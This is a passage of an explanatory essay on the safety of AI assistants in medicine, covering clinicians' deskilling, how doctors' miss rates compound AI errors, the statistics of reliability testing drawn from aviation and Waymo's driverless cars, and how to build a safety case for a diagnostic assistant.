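Nearly all the endoscopists in these studies had learned to search for adenomas before they used AI. A trainee who has always had AI may never acquire the skill. This differs from deskilling because a doctor who has lost a skill can notice the loss and may recover it with practice, while one who never had it needs teaching and has no earlier standard to compare with. Comparing the same doctors before and after they started using AI can't detect a failure to learn, because these trainees have never worked without it.

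*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and finds that trainees detected more adenomas while using AI. It is still unknown how well they search without it after training.

The clearest experiment on failure to learn comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library new to all of them. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI. *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*, a summary of the trial, gives average scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper itself reports a gap of 4.15 points out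 of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. During the tasks, the typical engineer without AI ran into three errors and had to work out what caused them, compared with one error for the typical engineer with AI. Working through errors slows people down, but it may be part of how they learn to recognise mistakes made by other people or by an AI.

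How the engineers used the assistant seems to have mattered too. Seven of them asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They averaged 65% on the quiz, almost the same as the engineers without AI. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%, and another four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in learning. The trial also lasted only about an hour, and the engineers were told to finish the tasks quickly and took the quiz straight afterwards. It shows that people can learn less from a task when they complete it with AI, but not how much they would know after a year in a job.

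Longer studies have had trouble isolating the effect of AI. In a pilot analysis for *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams without it. But assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap can't be attributed to AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer learners practised differently from earlier ones, but also could not establish that AI was the cause.

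A study of accountants gives a clearer case of people losing a skill they once had. For *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues interviewed staff at a firm in northern Europe that had used a program to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. The work involves calculating how much value each asset loses every year, under different rules for accounts and for tax. After seven years the firm withdrew the program to simplify its computer systems. Experienced accountants then found they no longer knew how to do the work by hand, and had to relearn it on the job.

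Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing process. Accountants who rely on the program become complacent and stop paying attention to what it does. They practise less and check its results less carefully, so their understanding fades and they rely on it more. They and their managers may not notice this while the program works. The study rests on what 16 people, mostly at one firm, recalled in interviews, and nobody tested the accountants' skills before or after. But the accountants, unlike the Polish endoscopists, had seven years to lose their skills, and the interviews describe a loss of knowledge as well as attention.

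### How a better assistant can let through more errors

A loss of skill matters even when the assistant is working, because the doctor is supposed to catch its mistakes. If the AI is wrong in a fraction e of cases, and the doctor misses a fraction m of those errors, the share of all cases with an undetected error is

u = e × m

Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and the doctor misses 30% of its errors. Undetected errors then affect 3% of cases. A new version is wrong in only 5% of cases, but the doctor has come to rely on it and now misses 70% of its errors. Undetected errors now affect 3.5% of cases, so patients are slightly worse off even though the AI makes half as many mistakes. They benefit from the new version only if the doctor misses fewer than 60% of its errors.

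The miss rate can rise that far without any loss of skill. Out of 100 cases, the old version got ten wrong, and the doctor caught seven of these errors and missed three. If the new version avoids five of the seven that the doctor would have caught, five errors remain. The doctor still misses the same three, which are now 60% of the errors, so patients are no better off. A hospital whose doctors catch a smaller share of errors therefore shouldn't assume that they have become careless.

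The harm from a higher miss rate is limited, because a doctor can't miss more errors than the AI makes. Once the AI is wrong in fewer than 3% of cases, undetected errors must be rarer than they were at the start, though they may also be more dangerous.

The figures of 30% and 70% are illustrative. None of the colonoscopy studies measured m, which would require counting the adenomas that both the AI and the doctor missed. But finding an adenoma with no box around it takes the same kind of searching as working without AI, so doctors who get worse at one will probably get worse at the other.

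### Practice without the tool

Pilots fly by hand some of the time to keep up their skills, and several doctors want something similar in medicine. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues cite research in which heavy use of automation weakened pilots' manual skills. This research supports the concern that doctors could lose skills more strongly than it supports the proposed remedy, since it doesn't show how much practice a doctor would need.

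The Polish endoscopists already worked without AI in almost half of their examinations in the second period (648 of 1,382). If AI did cause the fall in their detection rate, this practice did not prevent it. The Japanese endoscopists also worked in rooms without AI, and their detection rate did not fall. The amount of time without the tool may therefore matter less than how doctors use that time. A session in which a colleague or a recording shows them what they overlooked would probably teach them more than another day of ordinary work, but this needs testing.

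Practice also requires that people actually work without the tool. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the group meant to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The Polish centres avoided this because the system switched off automatically.

Separate records are easier to justify, since a hospital can't respond to a decline it doesn't know about. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations from each period. An endoscopist who did 400 a year would need about four years to do that many, two for each period. A hospital could therefore monitor a whole department this way, but would struggle to monitor an individual doctor.

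### Cues that direct attention

Another remedy is to have the AI point out that something needs attention and leave the user to work out the answer. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared this with giving the answer in an experiment with about 300 chess players, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it told them only that the moment was critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

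Players who saw the best move did better on that move, but on the following moves, when they had no help, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Players who got only the warning improved less on the move itself but played better afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none. For expert players, the warning gave more than 70% of the benefit of being shown the move, while weaker players gained less from it.

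This is good evidence that a complete answer can disrupt a person's thinking within a single game, but the experiment did not test whether players kept their skills over months. The AI's advice was also very accurate, and a warning system that missed a critical moment might leave players less alert than no system at all.

The box in colonoscopy lies somewhere between the two. The doctor still judges what the growth is, but the AI does the searching, which is the skill in question. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, point out that current systems don't warn endoscopists when they have left part of the bowel wall unseen or are withdrawing the camera too quickly. Such warnings would prompt doctors to search more thoroughly, including for growths that the AI can't recognise.

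For the man with chest pain, an assistant could highlight the difference in blood pressure between his arms without naming a diagnosis. An experienced doctor would probably think of a torn aorta, and get practice in diagnosis. A junior doctor might not think of it, and the man may have only minutes. Poulidis and colleagues accept that a direct instruction is better when speed matters more than reflection, such as a cockpit system telling pilots how to avoid a collision. A hospital could use warnings like this for routine cases and training, and give the answer immediately in an emergency.

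### Skills that people can afford to lose

A reasonable objection is that people have always lost skills to machines and usually been better off. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite handwriting and changing gears by hand, and note that keeping up an obsolete skill takes time away from learning a useful one. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that endoscopists who leave some of the searching to AI could spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

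Whether a skill is still needed depends partly on what happens when the machine stops. The accountants could relearn theirs because a late calculation rarely injures anyone, but a doctor has no time to relearn how to recognise a torn aorta during a power cut. Many colonoscopies could wait a day or two for a repair, so a hospital might decide that it doesn't need endoscopists who can work without AI during short outages, provided it has a plan for urgent cases and for an attack that disables its computers for weeks.

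Suppose a hospital has 100 urgent cases a day and its AI assistant is out of service 1% of the time, or nearly four days a year. If its doctors' unaided error rate has risen from 10% to 30%, the outages lead to about 73 additional wrong decisions a year. If the assistant also reduces errors from 3% to 1% on the other days, it prevents about 720. The hospital is right to use it, but it could avoid most of the 73 by having a second system on separate computers, or by having a few specialists, rather than all its doctors, regularly work without AI.

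If the doctor's job is to check the AI, the doctor needs the skill to do so every day, not just during outages, so a backup machine is not enough. The hospital then has to preserve that skill or stop counting the doctor's review as a protection. A hospital whose safety argument relies on doctors taking over from the AI also needs recent evidence, from work done without the AI, that they still can.

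## How much testing would show that an assistant is safe enough

A hospital also needs evidence about the assistant itself, and the obvious way to get it is to try the assistant on many cases and count the mistakes. Engineers who build flight-control software, where an error can kill everyone on board, worked out decades ago that a test of practical length can support a claim of one failure in a thousand uses, but not the far lower rate that aviation demands. Aircraft makers get the rest of their confidence from understanding in detail how their software works, and nobody yet understands a language model that well.

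### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

In aviation, a catastrophic failure is one that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. It must be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the working life of all aircraft of one type. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate that the failure rate must therefore be no worse than about one per billion flight hours, because the aircraft of a modern type make between 100 million and a billion flights in total, lasting about 90 minutes on average.

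Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that makes this seemingly extreme target look reasonable. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a system that only just meets the target still has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and each aircraft has many such systems. The official figure they quote excluded software faults, for which the standard of the time prescribed good working methods but did not require a measured failure rate.

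### How engineers certify flight software

Engineers begin by describing the aircraft and its surroundings, including the weather, the pilots, and how often each sensor fails. They state what the system must do, such as hold the aircraft at a set altitude. They also look for ways it could cause harm, such as pushing the nose down without a command, and write a safety requirement for each hazard. A standard one is that no single fault may cause a catastrophe. They specify how the system will work only after writing these requirements. Then they write the code and check it against the specification.

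Traceability connects these steps. Engineers can link every requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it, and every piece of code to the requirement it serves. They have to show separately that any code serving no requirement, such as the unused part of a software library, does no harm.

The checks are mostly code reviews, automated analysis and tests, and they work. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the software against its safety requirements. The accidents came from mistakes in the requirements. Before the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger that the flight controls could act on false readings from one faulty sensor. An assistant could meet every written requirement and still miss a torn aorta if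 nobody had written a requirement to compare the blood pressure in both arms.

Some makers also use design diversity, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the aircraft follows the majority. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about once in 93 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in any one hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Butler and Finelli (1993) give this calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* to show how much the result depends on independence.

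Separately written versions of a program can't be assumed to fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail. Using several versions still makes a system safer, but nobody can say by how much. A hospital that asks two language models for a diagnosis likewise can't say how much safety the second model adds.

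### The rule of three

Suppose an assistant has the same chance p of failing on every case. The chance that n independent cases all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a value of p is implausible if it would produce such a clean test less than 5% of the time. The largest plausible value therefore satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

and since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small,

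p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table shows how many cases without a failure a hospital would need to support various claims, how long it would take to collect them at 100 cases a day, and how much time experts would spend grading the answers at ten minutes each.

| Claim: fewer failures than one in | Clean cases needed | Time at 100 cases a day | Grading time |
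|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 3 days | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days | 500 hours |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 months | 5,000 hours |
| 1 million | 3 million | 82 years | 500,000 hours |

A single failure raises the number of cases needed for the one-in-1,000 claim from 3,000 to about 4,750. Bloomfield and Rushby exaggerate, for a target this modest, when they call the number of tests needed once failures occur "astronomical". But engineers usually repair a fault when they find it, and the repaired program then needs a new test.

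For one failure in a billion hours, an aircraft system would have to run for three billion hours without a failure. One system would take about 342,000 years, and 1,000 copies running day and night would take 342 years. Bloomfield and Rushby give a lower figure of around 115,000 years for one system because they apply a weaker standard. According to a formula of Littlewood and Strigini's, someone who knows nothing else about a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing should put the chance of another t clean hours at

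t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a billion clean hours, this gives even odds of another billion.

### What the papers of 1993 concluded

Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. They also considered fixing bugs as tests reveal them and extrapolating from the improvement. One program they examined failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair, 0.26% after the third and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the reliability aviation requires after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

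Faults that cause frequent errors show up first, so each later repair takes longer and helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They concluded that no existing method could show that a system with complex software met such a target. A good record with earlier products helps only a little. If a company's method has succeeded on all ten of its previous systems, and nobody knows anything else about the method, their formula gives the next system an 11/12 (92%) chance of success.

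Standards for safety-critical software reflect these limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements made during development, because the available methods did not produce results "in which confidence can be placed".

Neither paper implies that testing is useless for modest targets. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini object to readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence someone can feasibly collect.

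Butler and Finelli found an exception to their conclusion for systems that rarely receive inputs. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so an hour of flight contains at least 36,000 chances to fail. A system that gets one input a day has far fewer, and if a computer could test each input in a tenth of a second, engineers could demonstrate very high reliability in about 16 months. A diagnostic assistant is more like the second system, since each patient is one case and a supplier can run thousands of cases at once. But someone also has to judge whether each answer is right, which would occupy about 280 doctors for a year if there were three million cases.

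### What a clean test takes for granted

The rule of three applies only if the test cases are a random sample of the cases the assistant will get in use. Exam questions are not such a sample, and neither are last year's patients if doctors have since learned to ask the assistant about different problems. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, so a hospital can't assume another hospital's result applies to it.

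Even a perfect sample contains few of the most dangerous cases. If 1% of patients with chest pain have a torn aorta, a test on 3,000 such patients includes about 30 tears. Catching all 30 would support only the claim that the assistant misses fewer than one tear in ten. To support a claim of fewer than one in 1,000, the hospital would need 3,000 patients with tears, which means searching the records of about 300,000 patients with chest pain. It would also have to test the assistant on patients without tears, because an assistant that always suggested a tear would pass the first test.

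The trials must also be independent. If a supplier writes ten versions of each of 300 patients' notes, and the assistant tends to get all ten right or all ten wrong, the 3,000 trials give little more information than 300 would, and the bound is about 1% instead of 0.1%. Asking the same question ten times shows how much the random choice of tokens affects the answer, but it adds no new patients. Server faults can also cause runs of failures, as Anthropic's "sticky" routing did, so a month without failures may be weak evidence about the next one.

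Someone has to recognise each failure. If reviewers notice only a fraction d of them, the bound rises to

3 / (d × n)

The doctors in Lahore seem to have given the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. If reviewers noticed the same share of an assistant's failures, 3,000 apparently clean cases would support a claim of one failure in 620, not one in 1,000. The formula also assumes that reviewers are equally likely to miss any failure, which is false if they learned from the same outdated guideline as the assistant.

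Finally, the system must stay the same throughout the test. Strictly speaking, a new set of weights, system prompt or inference engine restarts the count. A hospital that sees 100 suitable cases a day needs a month to collect 3,000, so the hospital will never finish if its supplier updates the assistant every two weeks. A paired test can show that the new version is about as accurate as the old one on average, but not that a rare and dangerous mistake is still rare.

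### Why the system is larger than the model

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby apply aviation's experience to AI through four questions about critical systems. The first is what the system is. Hazards arise where a machine interacts with its surroundings, so they argue that nobody can assess a component's safety in isolation. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and it approves software as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

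By the same reasoning, a regulator could at most certify an assistant with a given harness, used by certain doctors on certain kinds of patient, because nobody could certify a language model itself as safe for medicine. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that many failures happen because engineers draw the system's boundary too narrowly and leave out the users or the way the supplier delivers updates. They give the example of CrowdStrike, whose faulty security update crashed computers around the world in 2024. The Claude and Ollama cases support their warning, since faults outside the models' weights made the answers worse in both.

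Their next question is how good the system has to be, which is partly a political question because the people who bear a risk may not be those who benefit. They add that a minor risk can become intolerable when a system repeats it on a vast scale. An assistant that seriously harmed one user in 100,000 might be acceptable in a single clinic, but if it answered medical questions for ten million people a day, it would seriously harm 100 of them.

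They also argue that a critical system needs different engineering methods, not just more effort with everyday ones. These methods normally depend on knowing how the software works in every circumstance, which engineers can't yet do for a learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend guards, simple components that check what the complicated one does. They compare the usual alternative, in which developers adjust the model itself, to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

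For the man with chest pain, a guard could be a fixed rule that blocks any advice to give anti-clotting drugs until the record shows similar blood pressures in both arms. Engineers could test this rule thoroughly, or even prove it correct, without knowing anything about the model. But a guard covers only hazards that someone has thought of. Some aortic tears cause no difference in blood pressure between the arms, and in those cases this guard would allow the advice.

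An assessment has to state both how safe the system is and how confident the assessors are in that judgment. Assessors who claim with 95% confidence that an assistant fails less than once in 1,000 cases should expect about one in twenty such claims to be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to set out their reasons in a structured argument and to look for doubts about it.

They also hold that testing a model from the outside, without understanding how it works, gives "very low confidence". That is right for aviation's target but too sweeping for a target of one failure in 1,000 cases. For that target, 3,000 cases without a failure are good evidence if the sampling and grading are sound. They are more convincing about the system's boundary, which affects tests of any size.

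Aviation regulators have not yet solved these problems for machine learning. According to *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has published initial guidance for particular uses of machine learning and a roadmap that calls for a human-centred approach. The guidance covers the development of the AI, the people who work with it, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. The EU's AI Act also requires future aviation rules to take its high-risk requirements into account.

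Existing aviation standards fit machine learning badly. According to a review that Stroeve and colleagues cite, the problems include tracing requirements and verifying datasets. Engineers can identify the line of code that limits how steeply an aircraft climbs, but usually not the weights that make a model flag a possible torn aorta. Stroeve and colleagues say that AI for cockpits and air traffic control rooms is still in research and development. Aviation therefore has no certified example for hospitals to copy. Stroeve and colleagues' own framework also excludes generative AI, which includes language models.

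### What 270 million miles can show

Driverless cars have a much longer record of use. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has analysed more than 270 million miles through June 2026. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. The last two columns of the table are approximate figures derived from Waymo's published reductions.

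| Type of crash | Reduction | Expected from human drivers | Involving Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 1,026 | 185 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 435 | 78 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 58 | 3 |

Chance can't explain a difference between 58 and 3. If the human figures are a fair comparison, the true reduction in serious crashes would be at least 85%, even with a generous allowance for luck. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by IIHS, which car insurers fund, also found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police.

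Deaths are so rare that the same miles reveal much less about them. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a fatal crash to show that they were no worse than American drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives their answer:

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

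Waymo has almost reached this distance, but the calculation assumes no fatal crashes, and the 95% figure combines deaths with serious injuries. One fatal crash would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. If all three serious crashes were fatal, Waymo's rate would be about the same as the national average. Its cars probably do cause fewer deaths, since they have far fewer serious crashes of any kind, but that is an inference from injuries.

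Proving a larger improvement would take much longer. To show that its cars were ten times safer than that average, Waymo would need about 2.75 billion miles without a death. It drives more than four million miles a week, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), so it would need about another 12 years at the present pace.

Results for single cities are also weaker than the total. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the distance Waymo had driven. Waymo had none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of the same result. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may partly reflect inconsistent decisions about which crashes count as reportable.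 AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that Waymo's rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, on a small sample. A small hospital that tests an assistant without other hospitals will get results as uncertain as those for Atlanta or Austin.

### Construction zones on the freeway

Waymo's record also depends on where its cars drove. An earlier version of Waymo's data page compares the cars with human drivers only on surface streets, not freeways. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

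On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a section of Route 101 near San Francisco that was closed for construction. The same week, another Waymo car seemed to try to get around a highway patrol that was holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped its freeway rides across the country, the second such halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

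These events are consistent with the 82% reduction. A car that enters a construction zone and hits nobody isn't counted as an injury crash, but the next one might hit a worker. The regulator was right not to wait for the crash count to show the danger, because by then people would have been hurt. Airlines and their regulators also investigate minor incidents because they may be early signs of a catastrophe.

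The problem's return after May also illustrates Littlewood and Strigini's warning that a repair can fail or introduce a new fault. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired system for a long time. Safe miles driven before the repair don't show that it worked.

A hospital would find it harder to collect evidence like Waymo's. A crash is obvious, and American companies have to report crashes of driverless cars to the federal government, though IIHS considers even these data inadequate for monitoring the cars. When an assistant gives wrong advice, the patient may get worse days later in another department, and staff may not connect the decline to the advice. A hospital would have to follow up a random sample of its patients to learn how often the advice was wrong. It would also have to record near misses, such as a torn aorta that the assistant missed and the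 doctor caught.

### Whether an assistant has to meet aviation's target

An assistant that only advises doctors can probably meet a much lower standard than flight controls, because it affects one patient at a time and a doctor may catch its mistakes. Suppose a hospital will accept one serious injury from bad advice in 100,000 consultations. If doctors miss 38% of dangerous suggestions, and one in ten of those they miss causes a serious injury, the assistant can give dangerous advice once in about 3,800 consultations and stay within that limit. The hospital could support a claim that the assistant meets this standard with 11,400 test cases in which it gives no dangerous advice, which is expensive but possible.

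The weak point is the 38% miss rate. If doctors come to trust the assistant and miss 80% of its dangerous suggestions, the limit falls to one in 8,000, and the hospital needs 24,000 clean cases. Members of the public who use an assistant alone have no doctor to catch its mistakes. Using the lower target therefore requires measuring how often the assistant's users miss dangerous suggestions.

A different reply is that an assistant should be compared with people who work without one, not with perfection. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that human surgeons make so many mistakes that even a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk of surgery. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American highway safety officials, argues in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the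 deaths that human drivers cause.

This standard also makes testing much easier, because human error is common enough to measure. If unaided doctors missed 5% of torn aortas, a hospital could support the claim that doctors with the assistant miss fewer by testing them on 60 tears, provided they caught every one. The Penda study made this kind of comparison and found fewer errors with the assistant.

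Two objections limit this reply. First, the public may not accept the comparison. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that cutting Germany's annual road deaths from 3,200 to 320 would still be "a disaster" if driverless cars caused the remaining deaths. Second, Streetsblog USA argues that human drivers set too low a bar. A hospital should likewise compare an assistant with the best affordable alternative, such as a second doctor, not only with one tired doctor at night.

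The other objection is that an average can hide a new danger, such as more missed torn aortas. The comparison with unaided doctors seems the right standard for deciding whether to use an assistant, as long as the hospital makes it separately for each condition in which a mistake could kill. The hospital can't do this for every rare disease, so it will also need guards, or a rule that doctors don't use the assistant for untested conditions.

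### How much earlier evidence can replace testing

Aircraft makers never run the 342,000-year test because they start with strong evidence from the design. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how this evidence reduces the testing needed. Suppose that engineers, after examining a system, are 95% confident that it contains no faults. If it then runs for 1,000 hours without failing, they can expect it to run for another 10,000. Even assuming the worst possible failure rate if the system does have faults, the chance of a failure in those 10,000 hours is only about 3.6%.

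Most of that confidence comes from the design evidence. Even without testing, the chance of a failure could not exceed 5%, and the 1,000 hours of testing reduce it only slightly. This approach therefore helps little with a language model, because no one can be 95% confident that a language model never makes a mistake. The method could work for a guard made of a few fixed rules.

Bloomfield and Rushby also describe bootstrapping, a way to build up the evidence over time. A new aircraft type has few copies in service in its first year, so engineers need confidence in perhaps 100,000 hours, not a billion. With good design evidence, that takes about 10,000 hours of testing. The first year's failure-free hours then count as evidence for the second, when more aircraft are flying. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping from tests and experience alone, and points out that the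 earliest users bear the greatest risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that tests and experience alone are not enough, but consider the early risk ethical if it is always low enough.

A hospital could introduce an assistant in a similar way, starting with cases where a mistake is easy to reverse and having doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the assistant's. After 300 cases without a failure, it could claim a failure rate below one in 100, and after 3,000, below one in 1,000. It could allow riskier uses as this bound falls. Unlike an aircraft maker, the hospital would have little design evidence that the assistant was safe for the first patients, so it would have to rely on the doctors' own diagnoses to protect them. It would also need a contract that stops the supplier from changing the assistant before the count is complete.

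## A safety case for a diagnostic assistant

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A hospital may already have test results for its diagnostic assistant, a measurement of how often its doctors catch the assistant's mistakes, and a contract that restricts the supplier's changes, but none of these shows by itself that patients will be safe. Writing a safety case makes the hospital state assumptions it would otherwise leave unstated, for instance that the system it tested is the one its doctors use.

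Britain's nuclear industry introduced formal safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). They are now mandatory in British defence, nuclear power and railways, and England's National Health Service (NHS) requires them under its clinical safety standards. This kind of regulation sets a goal and leaves the operator to argue how its system meets that goal. This suits new technology, for which nobody yet knows what detailed rules to set, but it also lets the operator choose which argument to make.

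### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the assistant misses fewer than one torn aorta in 100". The context is where the claim applies, here adults who come to this hospital with chest pain. The evidence might be a test in which the assistant detected all 300 torn aortas. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. In this example, the 300 patients are a random sample of the hospital's patients with torn aortas, so the rule of three gives a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

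A defeater is a specific reason why the claim might be false or the evidence insufficient. Suppose the hospital found the 300 patients by searching for those its doctors had diagnosed with a tear. The sample then leaves out the tears that doctors missed, which may also be the hardest for the assistant to detect. The hospital could answer this defeater by adding tears that were found only in later scans or autopsies.

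People often leave out the argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues describe a published example of a safety case for an advanced AI model that goes straight from the evidence to the claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Writing out the argument can reveal that a test result supports a claim less well than it seemed to.

### A real case from an NHS hospital

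*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case for a diagnostic assistant that NHS hospitals have used. The software, Paige Prostate, analyses digital images of prostate tissue and classifies each as benign or suspicious. On a suspicious image, it marks the spot most likely to contain cancer and can cover tissue it has classified as harmless with a fog-like overlay. If the software detects cancer, another module grades the tumour.

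Regulators had already approved the software, but Jia and colleagues argue that new hazards can arise from the way a hospital uses it. They mapped the work from biopsy to diagnosis, then looked for hazards and estimated the probability and severity of the harm each could cause. They recommend drawing each hazard as a "bow tie", with its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and between them the measures that prevent or limit harm. For the man with chest pain, the hazard might be advice that overlooks a torn aorta. One cause would be a missing blood pressure reading, and one consequence would be a dose of an anti-clotting drug.

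The FDA approved Paige's detection module only for a second read, in which pathologists make their own diagnosis before they see the software's. British approval also covers concurrent reading, in which pathologists can see the software's output from the start. The NHS workflow that Jia and colleagues describe uses concurrent reading. A pathologist who sees the fog first may search the tissue under it less carefully, so evidence from second reads doesn't show that concurrent reading is safe.

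*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* tested the software on patients at three NHS centres, introducing it in phases, starting with second reads. Pathologists changed their initial diagnosis or grade for 21 of 386 patients after seeing the software's output, and five of these changes could have affected treatment. In the University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026), Clare Verrill, who led the study and co-wrote the safety case, calls it "vital evidence" that the NHS can introduce such software safely. The study is good evidence that a second read prompts useful reconsideration, but much weaker evidence about rare harm. Even if none of the 1,049 reports written with AI assistance harmed a patient, the rule of three would support only a claim of fewer than one harm in 350 reports.

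### An illustration for the chest-pain assistant

The following safety case is an illustration with invented limits. Its top claim is that a named version of the assistant causes fewer than one serious injury per 100,000 consultations when trained emergency doctors at one hospital use it to diagnose adults with chest pain. This claim covers only harm, so the hospital would need a separate comparison with unaided doctors to show that the benefits are greater.

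The hospital can divide the ten injuries per million among the ways they could occur. Let a be the rate of dangerous advice when everything works as intended, and s the additional rate from faults in software and chips. Let m be the share of dangerous advice that doctors miss, and k the chance that missed advice causes a serious injury. The assistant is unavailable for a fraction q of consultations, and w is the rate of additional serious injuries in those consultations because doctors have lost practice. The total rate is then approximately

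h = (a + s) × m × k + q × w

With a = 1/5,000, s = 1/50,000, m = 40%, k = 10%, q = 1% and w = 1/10,000, this gives 8.8 injuries per million from bad advice and 1 from outages. The total of 9.8 is just within the limit.

| Subclaim | Evidence needed | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Data and model: dangerous advice in fewer than one consultation in 5,000 | 15,000 randomly chosen cases without dangerous advice, and the supplier's record of its medical training data | The mistakes may be concentrated among patients with torn aortas |
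| Software and chips: faults add fewer than one dangerous answer in 50,000 | 150,000 answers from the live system, compared automatically with a trusted copy, and regular chip tests | The trusted copy may have the same wrong setting |
| Clinicians: doctors miss at most 40% of dangerous advice | Simulated records containing mistakes the assistant has really made | Doctors may be more careful in a test than on a busy night |
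| Fallback: outages affect at most 1% of consultations and add at most one serious injury per 10,000 of them | Outage records, drills, and results from regular shifts without the assistant | Outages may come when the hospital is busiest |
| Changes: no component changes without notice and new tests | A contract with the supplier and an automatic check of every version | The supplier may change a component that nobody listed |

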